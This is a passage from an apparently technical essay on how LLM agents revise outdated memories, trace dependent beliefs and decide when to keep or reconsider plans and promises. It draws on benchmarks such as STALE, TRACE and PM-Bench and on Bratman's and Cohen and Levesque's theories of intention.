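Another remedy is to remove contradicted entries before the agent reads its notes. Sun and Zhang (2026) tested this in *When Memory Lies*, using a game in which an agent crosses a frozen lake of 64 squares, some of them deadly holes. The agent had one note for each square, about 14% of them out of date, and could also see a current description of the whole lake. In the filtered condition, the model compared its notes with the current description, ten at a time, and the software removed those the model judged wrong.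 The table gives the results for GPT-4o.

| Notes available to the agent | Died | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| All notes | 74.4% | 14.4% |
| Notes left after one quick check of the whole set | 66.0% | 16.0% |
| Notes left after the check in batches | 31.6% | 32.8% |
| No notes | 28.0% | 28.8% |

The filter removed most of the harm, but an agent with no notes did about as well. This isn't surprising, because the game always shows its current state and old notes add little. Replacing the model's judgements with perfect labels made no detectable difference. Some agents still stepped into a hole after the software removed the false note about it, so outdated notes weren't the only problem.

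Filtering also depends on having a current observation that the agent can read accurately. When the lake appeared as a picture instead of text, GPT-4o became much worse at spotting outdated notes, and filtering gave no consistent benefit. A purchasing agent could check listed prices against a supplier's website, but it often has nothing current to compare a delivery time with.

Filtering hides an old entry temporarily, while marking it as *superseded* keeps the history and spares the agent from deciding again in later sessions whether the entry still holds. *MindMemOS* (2026) describes a system that looks for conflicts between sessions, archives the older entry and links the newer one to it. In one MemoryAgentBench case, the model gave the outdated answer while both versions were active and the expected answer after the system archived the old one. One case doesn't show how often this works,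 but it fits the evidence from Poikarayil and colleagues that an outdated version does the most damage when the model can see it. The agent should therefore read only the current version by default and open the history when a question concerns the past.

### When the newest version is the wrong one

All of these methods need a way to decide which version of an entry is current, and the time it was written is often a poor guide. If the agent records the 20 days and then finds an unread email from February, the figure in that email becomes its newest note but describes an earlier situation. So the agent should compare the dates when the facts were true.

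The newer information may also come from a worse source. An anonymous post claiming that supplier A now delivers in five days shouldn't replace a figure from the supplier's own invoice. *LatticeMind* (2026) describes a memory shared by several agents that compares conflicting entries by the strength and date of their evidence. It marks the entry that ranks higher as current and keeps the other as superseded or contested. A language model decides only when the entries tie.

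Sometimes both versions are true under different conditions. For example, Supplier A might deliver standard parts in 12 days and custom parts in 20. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) warns against treating such cases like real changes and corrections, where the newest version replaces the old one. The agent should add the missing condition to each entry and keep both. These conflicts are hard to find by wording alone. In *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026), a detector that looked for opposing words found only about 18% of the sets of memories that contained a conflict.

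When two reports disagree and nothing shows which is newer or more reliable, the agent should record the disagreement. *MoM* (2026) tested this with 140 pairs of reports that placed the same object in different locations, followed by evidence that resolved the conflict. A system that stored both reports as contested and then recorded the resolution correctly answered 97.9% of the questions asked after that evidence arrived. A store that kept all the messages usually detected the conflict but answered only 57.1% of those questions correctly. A rule that always accepts the newest report would have given one confident answer from the start, with an even chance of being wrong.

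An agent that leaves conflicts open gets fewer answers. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) compares always keeping the newest entry with using a resolver that follows fixed rules and can leave a dispute undecided. The resolver reduced incorrect overwrites by 67.8% on one benchmark and 45.3% on another, but it decided fewer cases.

If a purchasing agent has to order while delivery times of 12 and 20 days are both possible, it should order early enough for 20, as long as a few days of extra storage cost less than running out of stock. It should keep the entry marked as contested, so that in a later session it doesn't mistake the cautious choice for evidence that deliveries take 20 days.

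## Carrying a change through to whatever depends on it

Suppose that on 20 March supplier A closes the plant that fills its nearest warehouse but keeps the warehouse open. It tells customers about the closure but doesn't mention delivery times. The agent corrects its note that supplier A makes the product at that plant, and changes nothing else in its memory store. Over the following weeks the warehouse runs out, goods start to come from a plant further away, and deliveries take 20 days. When stock falls to 500 units, the agent orders as planned, which is now too late.

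The agent needed to know, or work out, that the delivery time and the reorder plan both depended on the plant. Comparing old and new versions of an entry wouldn't have helped, because the agent had only one version of each.

### Keeping the reasons for each belief

Unlike the AGM model, *truth maintenance systems* record which beliefs an agent derived from which. *An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) summarises an influential design that Jon Doyle described in 1979. A problem solver draws conclusions, and the truth maintenance system stores each one as an entry with a *justification*, a record of the beliefs that led to it. An entry can have several justifications. It is *in*, meaning that the agent should currently believe it, as long as every belief in at least one of its justifications is in. Otherwise it is *out*.

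If the purchasing agent had stored its reasons this way, the closure would have triggered these steps. The June promotion and the contract are new to the example.

| Step | Entry | Reasons on record | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The plant is open | Supplier A's website | Out, because of the closure notice |
| 2 | The nearest warehouse stocks the product | The plant is open | Out, because its only reason is out |
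| 3 | Deliveries take 12 days | The warehouse stocks the product, and supplier A's email gives 12 days | Out, because it needs both reasons |
| 4 | Reorder at 500 units | Deliveries take 12 days, and sales are 40 a day | Out, because it needs both reasons |
| 5 | Goods ordered by 1 May arrive before the June promotion | Deliveries take 12 days; or, separately, the contract limits delivery to 30 days | In, because the contract still supports it |

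The system finds these entries by following links from the plant. It leaves the sales figure alone because no link leads there.

An entry that is out may still be true. De Kleer distinguishes between not believing something and believing its opposite. Deliveries might still take 12 days if another plant is just as close, so the agent should stop relying on that figure and ask supplier A. If the answer is 20 days, the agent still has to work out the new threshold of 800 units, because a truth maintenance system can withdraw a plan but can't write a better one.

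The stored reasons also make it easy to undo a mistake. If the notice turns out to concern a different plant, the system marks the original plant as open again and restores the conclusions that followed from that, without having to derive them again.

De Kleer objected that Doyle's design allows only one consistent set of beliefs at a time, which makes comparing alternatives slow. His own system labels each entry with the sets of assumptions under which it holds. The reorder plan would have one set: the plant is open, the email is accurate and sales are steady. The entry about June would have two, one of which contains only the assumption that supplier A honours its contract. If the agent has heard only a rumour about the plant, it can look up what would hold if the plant is open and what would hold if it is closed, without withdrawing any entries.

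When assumptions contradict each other, the system records them together as a *nogood*, a set of assumptions that can't all be true. For example, if an order takes 20 days, the plant can't be open and the email accurate at the same time, so the system records that pair. Either assumption may still hold without the other, and entries that don't need both are unaffected. De Kleer had used the same reasoning to find faults in electronic circuits, where each assumption is that one component works. However, the number of sets can grow exponentially with the number of assumptions.

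### Changes that nobody has linked to anything

A truth maintenance system depends on the problem solver to supply every reason. Language-model agents rarely write down their reasons, so they have to notice for themselves what a change affects. Chao and colleagues built STALE to measure how well agents do this. Each of its 400 scenarios contains an implicit conflict between an old statement by a user and a later one. In half of them, both statements concern the same attribute, such as where the user lives. In the other half, the conflict is *propagated*, meaning a change in one attribute undermines another, as the plant closure undermines the delivery time.

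Language models wrote the statements, and human experts reviewed and edited them. Chao and colleagues then placed the two conversations among unrelated ones, in histories of up to 150,000 tokens. Each scenario has three questions, which makes 1,200 in total. For the user who cycled to work and later broke a leg, they are roughly these:

- **Direct:** Does the user still cycle to work?
- **False premise:** Since the user rides every day, can you create a maintenance plan for the bike?
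- **Unprompted:** Can you suggest a commute plan for this week?

A direct question to the purchasing agent would be whether supplier A still delivers within 12 days. If a manager asks when to order, "given the 12-day delivery", the question contains a false premise. Drafting next month's order is the unprompted case, and it most resembles an agent's ordinary work.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the systems Chao and colleagues tested. The first figure in each pair is for same-attribute conflicts and the second is for propagated ones.

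| System | Direct | False premise | Unprompted | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 / 69 | 30 / 14 | 71 / 55 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76 / 42 | 4 / 3.5 | 39 / 23 | 31.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35 / 9 | 2 / 2 | 29 / 17 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 30 / 9.5 | 0 / 0 | 11 / 1.5 | 8.7 |
| GPT-4o mini with LightMem | 52.5 / 21.5 | 1 / 0.5 | 23.5 / 7.5 | 17.8 |
| GPT-4o mini with CUPMem | 91 / 89 | 78 / 75 | 32 / 43 | 68.0 |

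Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best of the plain models. On same-attribute conflicts, it recognised 92% of the changes when asked directly, but when a question assumed the old fact was still true, it rejected that premise in only 30% of cases.

Some of the propagated conflicts require a bold guess. In one example, a user who had grown used to life in Portland mentions finding a bark scorpion in a boot during a spell of dry heat, and the assistant is supposed to conclude that the user has moved. A careful assistant might ask first, since the user might only be travelling. Every scenario contains a real change, so the scores don't show how often a system would withdraw something that was still true.

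### Retrieving the new fact and answering from the old one

Chao and colleagues tested five existing memory systems on GPT-4o mini, and only LightMem scored higher than the plain model, which was given a shortened history. Zep scored 6.0%, despite its careful timestamps.

LightMem's records show that when the new statement arrived, the system looked up the three most similar stored entries, and the old statement was among them in 60.5% of cases. The system marked only 3.3% of those old entries as needing an update, so both versions usually stayed in the store with equal status.

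When answering, the system retrieved the new statement for 77.5% of the direct and false-premise questions. Even with the new statement retrieved, it wrongly answered 56.1% of the direct questions and 99.0% of the false-premise ones. The old statement usually ranked first for these questions because they repeat its wording. It ranked first for only a quarter of the unprompted questions, which don't repeat its wording. The system still failed 78.6% of the unprompted questions for which it retrieved the new statement, so better ranking alone wouldn't have solved the problem.

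Chao and colleagues also measured two Qwen models' attention, the internal weights that determine how strongly a model draws on each part of its input. They found little attention from the new conversation to the old one. The models seem to weigh the two conversations only once a question arrives, rather than reconciling them as they read. The evidence is correlational and comes from small samples, but it suggests making the comparison a separate step.

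### How newer models do

These scores date from May 2026, and a model has since scored higher on a similar test. *TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adapts STALE's propagated conflicts to a team. One agent leaves, four others change the shared state, and the first agent returns with its old notes. Gemini 3 Flash answered 70.3% of the questions correctly without special help. Gemini 3.1 Pro had averaged 46% on propagated conflicts in the original test, but the two figures aren't strictly comparable because the new setting may be easier. Progress is also uneven, as Qwen3.5-122B scored only 28.3% in the team setting and a DeepSeek V4 model 22.1%.

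*When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* reports a similar gap between recognising a problem and acting on it. The models tested, which included Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were better at noticing and describing a conflict between memories than at expressing suitable doubt or asking the question that would settle it. None of these experiments used the strongest models of late 2026, which probably do better.

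### Judging old entries when news arrives

CUPMem, the prototype that Chao and colleagues built in response, makes the comparison when it stores new information. It files every memory under a fixed scheme of topics and subtopics. When a new conversation arrives, a language model extracts the possible changes, and the system collects old entries that they might affect. It takes entries on the same subtopic, entries on subtopics that the model flags as possibly affected, and a few from a general search. For the plant closure, the second group should include the delivery time.

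The model then keeps each old entry, marks it stale, replaces it or marks it unknown. The model that answers questions can treat only active entries as current and use stale ones as history. An entry marked unknown rules out the old value without supplying a new one.

With GPT-4o mini as its model, CUPMem scored 68.0%, compared with 8.7% for GPT-4o mini alone. It did best on the tests that other systems had failed most, and it rejected about three quarters of the false premises. But without prompting, it acted on a change in only 32% of same-attribute cases and 43% of propagated ones, compared with 71% and 55% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

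Much of that weakness may have come from GPT-4o mini, an old, small model. When Xiong and colleagues ran CUPMem with a newer Qwen model on 60 of their team episodes, it scored 80.6% overall and 75% on the unprompted questions. It used about two million tokens per episode, roughly nine times as many as the simplest methods. CUPMem also needs somebody to define its topics in advance. The existing topics cover a person's daily life, so a purchasing agent would need a new set for plants, warehouses and contracts.

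TRACE, a system by Xiong and colleagues, checks an agent's notes when the agent returns to them. It first scans broadly for events during the absence that might affect a saved entry, then judges each pair of event and entry. TRACE raised Gemini 3 Flash's score from 70.3% to 88.8% and Qwen3.5-122B's from 28.3% to 52.3%. Removing the search for implicit conflicts lowered the Qwen score by 26 points. TRACE used a quarter of CUPMem's tokens but scored only 58.9% on the same 60 episodes. It brought no consistent gain on another benchmark, where the updates were explicit.

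### Following recorded links

Using a language model to find affected entries is expensive and unreliable. If an agent has recorded what each entry depends on, code can find them by following those links. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, present their system as a truth maintenance system for notes in ordinary language. A language model judges which entries the new evidence directly replaces, and code then follows two types of link from those entries, "supports" and "used by".

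PACMI replaces the states *in* and *out* with four states. In one example, an agent has a note about a hotel, a claim based on the note, and a decision based on the claim. When the agent learns that the hotel is sold out, the note becomes *superseded*, the claim *needs verification*, and the decision becomes *historical only*. Everything else stays *active*, including a similar note that doesn't depend on the sold-out hotel. A system that withdrew entries by similarity might have removed that note too.

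Wang and colleagues tested PACMI on 100 cases with three questions each. It answered 99% of the questions correctly, compared with 90% for the strongest alternative, a system that links related notes but doesn't track whether they are still valid. The whole difference came from questions with a false premise.

Following the links contributed surprisingly little to this result. Without that step, errors rose from 3 to 11 out of 300, a difference that may be due to chance (p = 0.057). Removing a separate check for false premises had a much larger effect, raising errors on the 100 false-premise questions from 3 to 50.

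The links could add little in this test. Each case had only six old notes, and the system showed the answering model five entries, which nearly always included the new evidence, so the model could work out the consequences itself. The links might help more for a purchasing agent with hundreds of notes, which would rarely see everything relevant at once, but Wang and colleagues didn't test this.

They also supplied all the links by hand. Every case had the same two-link chain, and everything along it really was affected. The experiment therefore can't show how PACMI performs when links are missing, or whether it withdraws too much.

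One of the alternatives rewrote old notes to match the new evidence. It answered only 42% of questions about the past correctly, because it had overwritten the earlier values.

### Checking the draft against what has changed

An agent can also check a draft for outdated assumptions before sending it. Listing the draft's claims and checking each one often fails, as Sun and He (2026) explain in *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, because a draft can depend on an assumption that isn't written in it. For example, a draft order for 600 units, placed when stock reaches 500, doesn't include the 12-day delivery time, but a different delivery time would have led to a different order.

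In tests, GPT-5.5 found the outdated assumption in 88% of answers to direct questions and in all answers to false-premise questions, but in only 38% of answers to unprompted ones. Giving it examples or asking it to reason step by step lowered the 38% to 13%.

Their system, StateAuditor, therefore also works in the opposite direction, listing what has changed and checking whether the draft is consistent with each current value. A language model then proposes changes from an old value to a new one, with a quotation for each value and a short explanation of how the change affects the draft. Code checks that each quotation comes from a single stored entry and that the new value's entry is later than the old one's. If a change passes, the system rewrites the draft.

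Sun and He ran all 400 STALE scenarios with Claude Sonnet 5 writing the drafts. The drafts alone scored 39.5%, an earlier version of StateAuditor raised this to 68.6%, and the full version reached 73.6%. On unprompted questions, the full version scored 80.5% for same-attribute conflicts and 75.5% for propagated ones. A control with the same evidence and number of model calls, but without the proposed changes, scored 69.2%, so most of the gain over the earlier version came from naming the change explicitly. A variant that saw all three questions about a scenario together scored 87.9%, but an agent wouldn't see them together in practice.

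The checks in code did not measurably improve accuracy. They also can't detect whether a later statement replaces an earlier one. In a test, the code accepted all 290 pairs of genuine, correctly ordered quotations in which the later one didn't replace the earlier. If supplier A closed a plant that makes something else, the quotations and dates would still pass.

On direct questions about propagated conflicts, the full version of StateAuditor scored 63.0%, below its predecessor's 67.5%. On a harder set of 120 scenarios, neither version of the final check produced a clear gain. The system also rewrote 80% of answers that involved no conflict, mostly to add a request for confirmation, and model judges rated 56–94% of a sample of these requests unnecessary. A setting that repairs answers but never asks questions rewrote 3% of these answers and still scored 72.3%.

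### Withdrawing too much

Any of these repairs can remove an entry that is still justified. The entry about the June promotion still held after the plant closure because the contract also supported it. Park, Lim and Choi (2026) found in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* that language models often miss such second reasons.

In the simplest task, a model has to choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody has priority, the one with the highest score. Candidate B has both. After the model chooses B, the user withdraws B's priority and asks again. The answer should still be B, because B has the highest score. Ten open-weight models all chose correctly at first, but on average they kept the right answer only 46.7% of the time. When another candidate had the highest score, so that the answer should change, they were right 93.1% of the time.

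Some models apparently treated the withdrawal as a reason to exclude the candidate. De Kleer had warned against confusing the loss of a reason for a belief with a reason for its opposite. Letting the models write a short explanation before answering raised the 46.7% to 74.5%. Telling them to review the remaining evidence added 8.6 points on this task, but only about three on average across four tasks. Further training on a task helped much more, though little of the improvement carried over to other tasks. The largest of these models had 32 billion parameters, and stronger ones may do better.

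A purchasing agent can avoid some of these errors by listing independent reasons separately, as in the table of withdrawals. Code can then determine that the contract alone supports the entry. If the agent writes "12-day delivery and 30-day contract" as a single reason, code will withdraw the entry when either half no longer holds.

Long chains can also make an agent revise too much, because most real links are weaker than logical ones. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the closure slows deliveries to 20 days. That would certainly break the reorder plan, which has only half a day to spare. If the contract didn't exist, slower deliveries might have only a 5% chance of making goods late for June. The closure would then have an 80% chance of breaking the plan but only a 4% chance of making the June entry wrong. A system that can only mark entries as in or out would withdraw both. PACMI's middle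 state is better, but it still doesn't distinguish 80% from 4%. The agent should carry these probabilities along the chain and use them to decide which entries are worth checking.

### Links that nobody recorded

Following recorded links takes little computation and is predictable, but it misses any dependency that wasn't recorded. The agent can't always recover a missing link later. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of persistent memory, points out that if a system hasn't stored where its information came from, an auditor can examine only the current values and has to guess how they led to a past action. A language model can propose the missing links, but its errors add up when it has many entries to judge.

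Suppose the store has 200 entries and the plant closure affects three. A model that flags 90% of affected entries and 2% of unaffected ones will flag, on average, 2.7 of the three affected entries and 3.9 of the others, so more than half of its flags will be wrong. If the agent deleted every flagged entry, it would lose about four good entries with each such change. If it only marks them for checking, each false alarm leads to at most one unnecessary check.

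Narrowing the search reduces false alarms. If the model checks only the 20 entries about supplier A, including the three affected ones, it will wrongly flag about one entry for every three such changes. But it will miss anything filed elsewhere, such as a budget that assumes deliveries from supplier A will stay cheap.

The right judgement is also not always clear. Two people independently rated 100 of the answers in Sun and He's study. Both preferred StateAuditor's answers overall, but they agreed on individual answers only slightly more often than by chance. An automated judge that agrees with another model may therefore share that model's errors.

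The purchasing agent would probably do best to record the links for its few plans, have a model scan for other links when important news arrives, and check each large order against the list of recent changes before sending it. The last check could catch the old threshold even if nobody had linked it to the plant. It works best while the list is short. In Xiong and colleagues' tests, TRACE's accuracy fell from 73% to 43% as absences grew longer, and the tokens it used per episode doubled. If the agent deals with each change as it arrives, the last check will have fewer errors to catch.

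## Deciding whether to keep a plan or a promise

Suppose that on 16 March the purchasing agent tells the head of sales that new stock will be in the warehouse by 10 April. It plans to order on 26 March and expects delivery in 12 days, which leaves three days to spare. On 25 March it learns that deliveries now take 20 days. The agent can correct its estimate with one edit, but that doesn't settle the promise, because the head of sales has relied on it and told a customer to expect the goods on 12 April.

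Plans also differ from estimates, which should follow the evidence. A plan is useful partly because the agent doesn't reconsider it at every step. If the agent decided again each morning which supplier to use, nobody could book storage or a delivery slot based on that decision.

### Why a plan should resist small changes

The philosopher Michael Bratman (1987) treats intentions as parts of larger plans that people leave incomplete and fill in later. *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992) gives two reasons for having such plans. Thinking takes time, so it helps to settle some questions before the moment of action. People also need to coordinate with others and with their own later activities. Once an agent has decided to buy from supplier A, it only has to work out when to order and where to store the goods, and it can ignore any option that conflicts with the purchase. It loses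 both advantages if it keeps reconsidering that decision.

The default is to leave a plan alone, but how strongly that default holds depends on what the agent learns. The agent has to reconsider if it learns that it can't carry out the plan, but normally doesn't need to if it finds another reason in favour of the plan. The difficult cases lie between these two, such as Bratman's example of somebody who has decided to go to the theatre and finds on arrival that the tickets cost more than expected.

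In such a case, reconsidering might not change the decision, or it might change the decision but gain less than it costs. Suppose supplier C cuts its price and switching would save 60, but the agent would spend 80 comparing terms and rebooking storage. The agent should stay with supplier A, even though it would have chosen supplier C if it were starting from nothing.

An agent can't weigh these pros and cons every time, because that would itself be a form of reconsidering. Bratman's solution is to rely on habits and judge them by their long-term results, including their effect on other people. For example, somebody who keeps lunch appointments finds it easier to make them. If a good habit leads somebody not to reconsider, carrying on was reasonable, even if they would have changed course had they stopped to think.

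The main objection comes from J. J. C. Smart, who raised it against a similar theory in ethics. If the only reason to follow a rule is that it has good results, it is "rule-worship" to follow it when breaking it would clearly have better results. Bratman replies that the habit doesn't cover clear cases. When changing the plan is obviously worth the trouble, a person should reconsider, unless they have some reason to distrust their own judgement.

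That exception matters a good deal for a language model, because an agent that reads a persuasive email from a rival supplier may find it obvious that it should switch, which is the effect the supplier intended. Bratman also suggests that the designer of an artificial agent may not need the exception for clear cases. The designer can build in whichever policy works best over the long run, even if the agent then sometimes sticks to a plan when dropping it would plainly be better.

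This could help with promises. Suppose a supplier offers a discount in March if the agent will buy again in June. By June the agent already has the discount, and if it counts only what it can still gain, it may have no reason to buy. A supplier that expects this won't offer the discount. Bratman discusses a similar puzzle, in which a billionaire pays people for intending to drink a mild poison, before the time comes to drink it. He thinks a reflective person would decline to drink once paid, but allows that a designer might build an agent that would drink it.

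### When an agent may drop a goal

Computer scientists turned Bratman's ideas into rules for software. Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), define commitment by the conditions under which an agent can drop a goal. Their central notion is the *persistent goal*, which has three parts:

- The agent believes that it hasn't achieved the goal yet.
- It has chosen a future in which the goal is achieved.
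- It will keep that choice at least until it believes either that the goal is achieved or that it never will be.

Under this definition, the purchasing agent would keep trying to get stock in by 10 April even if the customer cancelled on 28 March, because the goal would be neither achieved nor impossible. Rao and Georgeff, in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (1991), describe this as fanatical commitment. Cohen and Levesque also allow a *relativized* commitment, which depends on another belief or goal. The agent can drop the commitment when that belief or goal no longer holds.

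An agent should choose carefully what its promise depends on. If the promise depends on the agent's own estimate of 12 days, it lapses as soon as the estimate fails, which is when the head of sales most needs it. The promise should depend on whether the head of sales still wants the stock.

Munindar Singh raised the best-known objections to Cohen and Levesque's theory. The most serious, according to *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* (Creel, Menzel and Ioerger, 2007), is that a goal can come true without the agent doing anything. The theory assumes that an agent eventually drops every goal, and that it does so only when it believes the goal is achieved or impossible. If the agent never believes the goal is impossible, and is never wrong about having achieved it, the goal must be achieved, although nothing in this argument requires the agent to act. Creel and colleagues repair this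 by adding an assumption that agents don't put off acting for ever.

Each commitment needs a next action and a date for that action, because writing down "committed to having stock by 10 April" doesn't get the stock ordered.

Singh also objects that the agent can't intentionally do the same thing twice in a row. If its goal is to have just sent a reminder, the first reminder already achieves it. Creel and colleagues tie each action to the result the agent expects from it. The purchasing agent could likewise record that the first email is meant to ask supplier A for a date and the second to get a missing reply.

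Under both Bratman's habits and the persistent goal, the other person has no say in when a commitment ends. Early planning programs were designed to keep as many options open for as long as possible, which *Commitments for MAS* calls a fine idea for a single agent. But a promise is useful to the head of sales because it rules out some of the agent's options. *Dynamic Interactions Between Goals and Beliefs* describes a framework closer to a promise, in which an agent takes on a goal at somebody's request and stays committed unless that person cancels it. The agent still drops a goal it believes is impossible, but may resume it if that belief turns out to be wrong.

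### Bold and cautious agents

Experiments can help answer how often an agent should reconsider. David Kinny and Michael Georgeff ran some of the first in 1991, using a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid with obstacles and holes. An agent earned points by reaching holes, which appeared and disappeared as it moved. The world also kept changing while the agent planned, so planning took time it could have spent moving.

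One study compared three policies for reconsidering a plan. A *bold* agent finished its current plan before considering another, a *cautious* agent reconsidered at every step, and an agent in between reconsidered after a fixed number of steps. Bold agents scored better in a slowly changing world because they wasted no time reconsidering, while cautious agents did better when the world changed very fast. When planning took longer, bold agents did better relative to cautious ones.

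An invented example shows why both factors matter. Suppose a hole is ten steps away, each step takes one unit of time, and making a plan takes two. The bold agent plans once and arrives after 12 units. The cautious agent plans before every step and needs 30. If the hole lasts for 20 units, only the bold agent reaches it. If planning takes only 0.1 units, the cautious agent arrives after 11 units, just 0.9 later than the bold one. If the hole then vanishes after five units, the cautious agent turns round at once, while the bold agent walks on to an empty square.

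Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, reviews this work and its successors, and objects to policies that count steps, because whether an agent should reconsider depends on what has changed, not on time alone. Pollack and Ringuette, who created Tileworld, had used a rule based on what has changed. Their agent reopened its plan only when another hole was worth more than the current one by some fixed number of points. That works in Tileworld because every hole has a visible score, but suppliers have no such score.

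Schut and Wooldridge later had agents estimate whether deliberating was worth the time. In one version, the agent divides its average distance from squares on the grid by the number of holes it thinks have appeared since it last deliberated. It reconsiders its plan if the result is smaller than the distance to its current target. For example, if the average distance is 8 and two new holes have appeared, the result is 4, so an agent six steps from its target would reconsider. With one new hole, the result is 8 and the agent would keep its plan. Cariani notes that this method ignores how many points the holes are worth.

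Cariani proposes that an agent should reconsider when an alternative is much better in one respect that the agent can check with almost no effort. A purchasing agent might reopen its choice of supplier when a listed price is at least 15% below what it pays. Because the check must take much less effort than a full comparison, it will sometimes be wrong. The agent might reopen the plan, compare the suppliers fully and keep its current one because the cheaper one delivers more slowly. Cariani supports the proposal with argument rather than simulations, so we don't know how much better it would do than a fixed schedule.

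None of the agents in the Tileworld experiments had promised anyone that they would fill a particular hole. An agent whose plans other people rely on should reconsider them less often than these experiments suggest, because changing them also causes problems for those people.

### Remembering to act at the right time

An agent can also break a promise by forgetting it. Psychologists call remembering to do something later *prospective memory*. It differs from recalling a fact because the person has to remember without being asked.

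*PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) tested eight language models on a simulated week with 80 steps. At each step, the model chose an everyday activity and decided whether any of its 81 scored tasks was due, such as taking medicine at 21:00 or booking an appointment when a slot opened. It could see the time, its email and nine other sources of information only if it checked them. During the week, 11 messages cancelled, rescheduled or otherwise changed a task.

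The score penalises both missed tasks and actions that weren't due. If three tasks are due and the model does two of them plus one that isn't due, it scores 67%. The table covers five of the eight set-ups and gives averages over the eight models, except in the third column, which gives their total.

| Set-up | Score | Actions that weren't due | Changed tasks done on time | Tasks set on an earlier day done on time |
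|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 60.0% | 199 | 37.5% | 44.6% |
| Model keeps a to-do list | 62.8% | 134 | 41.7% | 37.5% |
| Model can switch on regular prompts to check | 65.1% | 178 | 44.4% | 50.0% |
| Automatic prompt every 30 minutes | 57.8% | 489 | 47.2% | 35.7% |
| Coordinator with three sub-agents | 45.2% | 273 | 20.8% | 10.7% |

More frequent prompts helped models catch changed tasks but also led them to do many things too early or unnecessarily. GPT-5.4 with optional prompts scored highest, at 79.1%. Optional prompts have the highest average mainly because of one small model, Qwen3-8B, which rose from 42.0% to 71.9%. Without that model, the to-do list has a slightly higher average, 65.0% against 64.1%. All the scores come from the same simulated week, so differences this small mean little.

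Results were weakest on tasks that depended on a hidden source other than the clock, with no set-up completing more than 16.7% of them on time. In one run, GPT-5.4 missed a task because, without a prompt in the story to do so, it never checked the library's notices. A purchasing agent would make the same mistake if it promised to act once the tariff consultation ended but never checked whether it had.

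*TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models speak up without being asked. In one of its 1,265 tasks, a user mentions putting a cello in the boot of a taxi, talks about other things and later says they have arrived. The model should mention the cello. In a control version, the user first deals with the cello, for example by taking it out, and the model should not mention it.

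With its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.2 gave the reminder in 98% of the simplest live cases, but it was right in only 44% of the settled ones. GPT-4o was right in 63% of the live cases and 83% of the settled ones. GPT-5.2 often gave reminders after the matter was settled. An agent with that habit would keep telling the head of sales that it owed an answer after giving one.

When the models failed to give a reminder, they could usually still recall the information. GPT-4o answered direct questions, such as where the cello was, correctly at least 98% of the time in conversations of up to 100,000 tokens. But its rate of unprompted reminders fell from over 90% to under 40% as the conversations grew. On tasks like the cello one, GPT-4.1 gave the reminder in 57% of cases when the user had only mentioned the fact, and in all of them when the user had asked for a warning. A purchasing agent should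 therefore record "tell the head of sales if the delivery will be late" as a task rather than count on noticing the connection later.

Newer models will probably do better on both tests, and better software already helps older ones. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (Bei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps a list of pending intentions and decides separately, at each step, whether to act on any of them. It removes a one-off intention when the agent has acted on it or the user has withdrawn it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 76% on PM-Bench with this system and 52% with no memory system. The best of the other memory systems reached 73%, so most of the gain doesn't depend on this design.

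Scullin and colleagues (2012), whose work Bei and colleagues draw on, found that people can also repeat an action by mistake when a completed intention comes back to mind. Su and colleagues compare this with agents that recommend preparing for an appointment whose date has passed. The causes may well differ. Agents also have a remedy that people lack, because software can keep a finished task out of what the model reads. The system in *Memory That Looks Forward* (2026) marks a settled commitment as invalid, so the record remains but the commitment no longer prompts the agent to act.

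For most promises, the agent shouldn't remove the task as soon as it acts. Bei and colleagues note that taking an action doesn't prove that the user's goal has been met. For example, an email to the head of sales may bounce. The agent should mark the promise as "answer sent" after sending the email, and close it only when it has evidence that the answer arrived.

### A procedure for plans and promises

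The record of a plan already lists what would overturn it. The agent should add which lesser news calls for a full comparison and which it can ignore. For the order from supplier A, the list might be:

| News | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Supplier A can't supply the product | Reopen the plan at once |
| Daily sales times delivery days exceeds 500 | Reopen the plan at once |
| Another supplier's listed price is at least 15% lower | Compare the two suppliers fully before the next order |
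| Another supplier's price is 3% lower | Keep the plan |
| Supplier A wins an award for reliability | Keep the plan |

The 15% threshold is a judgement call, and it should be higher when changing the plan would upset other people's arrangements. The agent can adjust it later. If full comparisons almost never change the agent's choice, the threshold is too low. The list also gives the agent some protection against persuasive messages, since an enthusiastic email from a rival would not match anything on it.

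With a promise, the agent first has to work out whether it can still keep it. As of 25 March, an order from supplier A would arrive on 14 April, four days late. Suppose supplier B could deliver by 4 April for an extra 300. The agent could then keep the promise, but at a higher cost than it expected. If it has authority to spend the 300, it should normally do so. Otherwise, it should ask whoever has that authority and tell the head of sales that the date is in doubt. The agent can cite the higher cost when asking to be released from the promise, but it is still bound by the promise until it is released.

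Notice should go out well before failure is certain. Suppose that hearing on 25 March instead of 10 April would save the head of sales 450 if the goods are going to be late, and that a needless warning would cost 20 in wasted time. If $r$ is the chance that the agent will miss the date, it should give notice when

$$450r > 20(1-r)$$

which is true for any $r$ above about 4%. Most people wait much longer, perhaps because warning somebody of a failure that may not happen is awkward. But the cost of needless warnings rises when there are many of them, because people stop reading them. The agent should therefore warn once and write again only if the expected date or the available choices change.

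A useful notice includes the original promise, what changed, the new expected date, the options and when the agent needs an answer. For example: "On 16 March I told you the stock would arrive by 10 April. Supplier A now needs 20 days, so an order placed today would arrive around 14 April. Supplier B can deliver by 4 April for an extra 300. Please tell me by noon tomorrow which you prefer."

The person the agent made a promise to can release the agent from it, and so can anyone with authority to answer for that person. In Singh's later work on commitments between software agents, the party that is owed something can likewise release the party that owes it. Neither a delay by Supplier A nor a change in the agent's own forecast releases the agent. Silence isn't a release either, since the head of sales may not have seen the message. If somebody else forwards a release, the agent should confirm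 it before acting on it.

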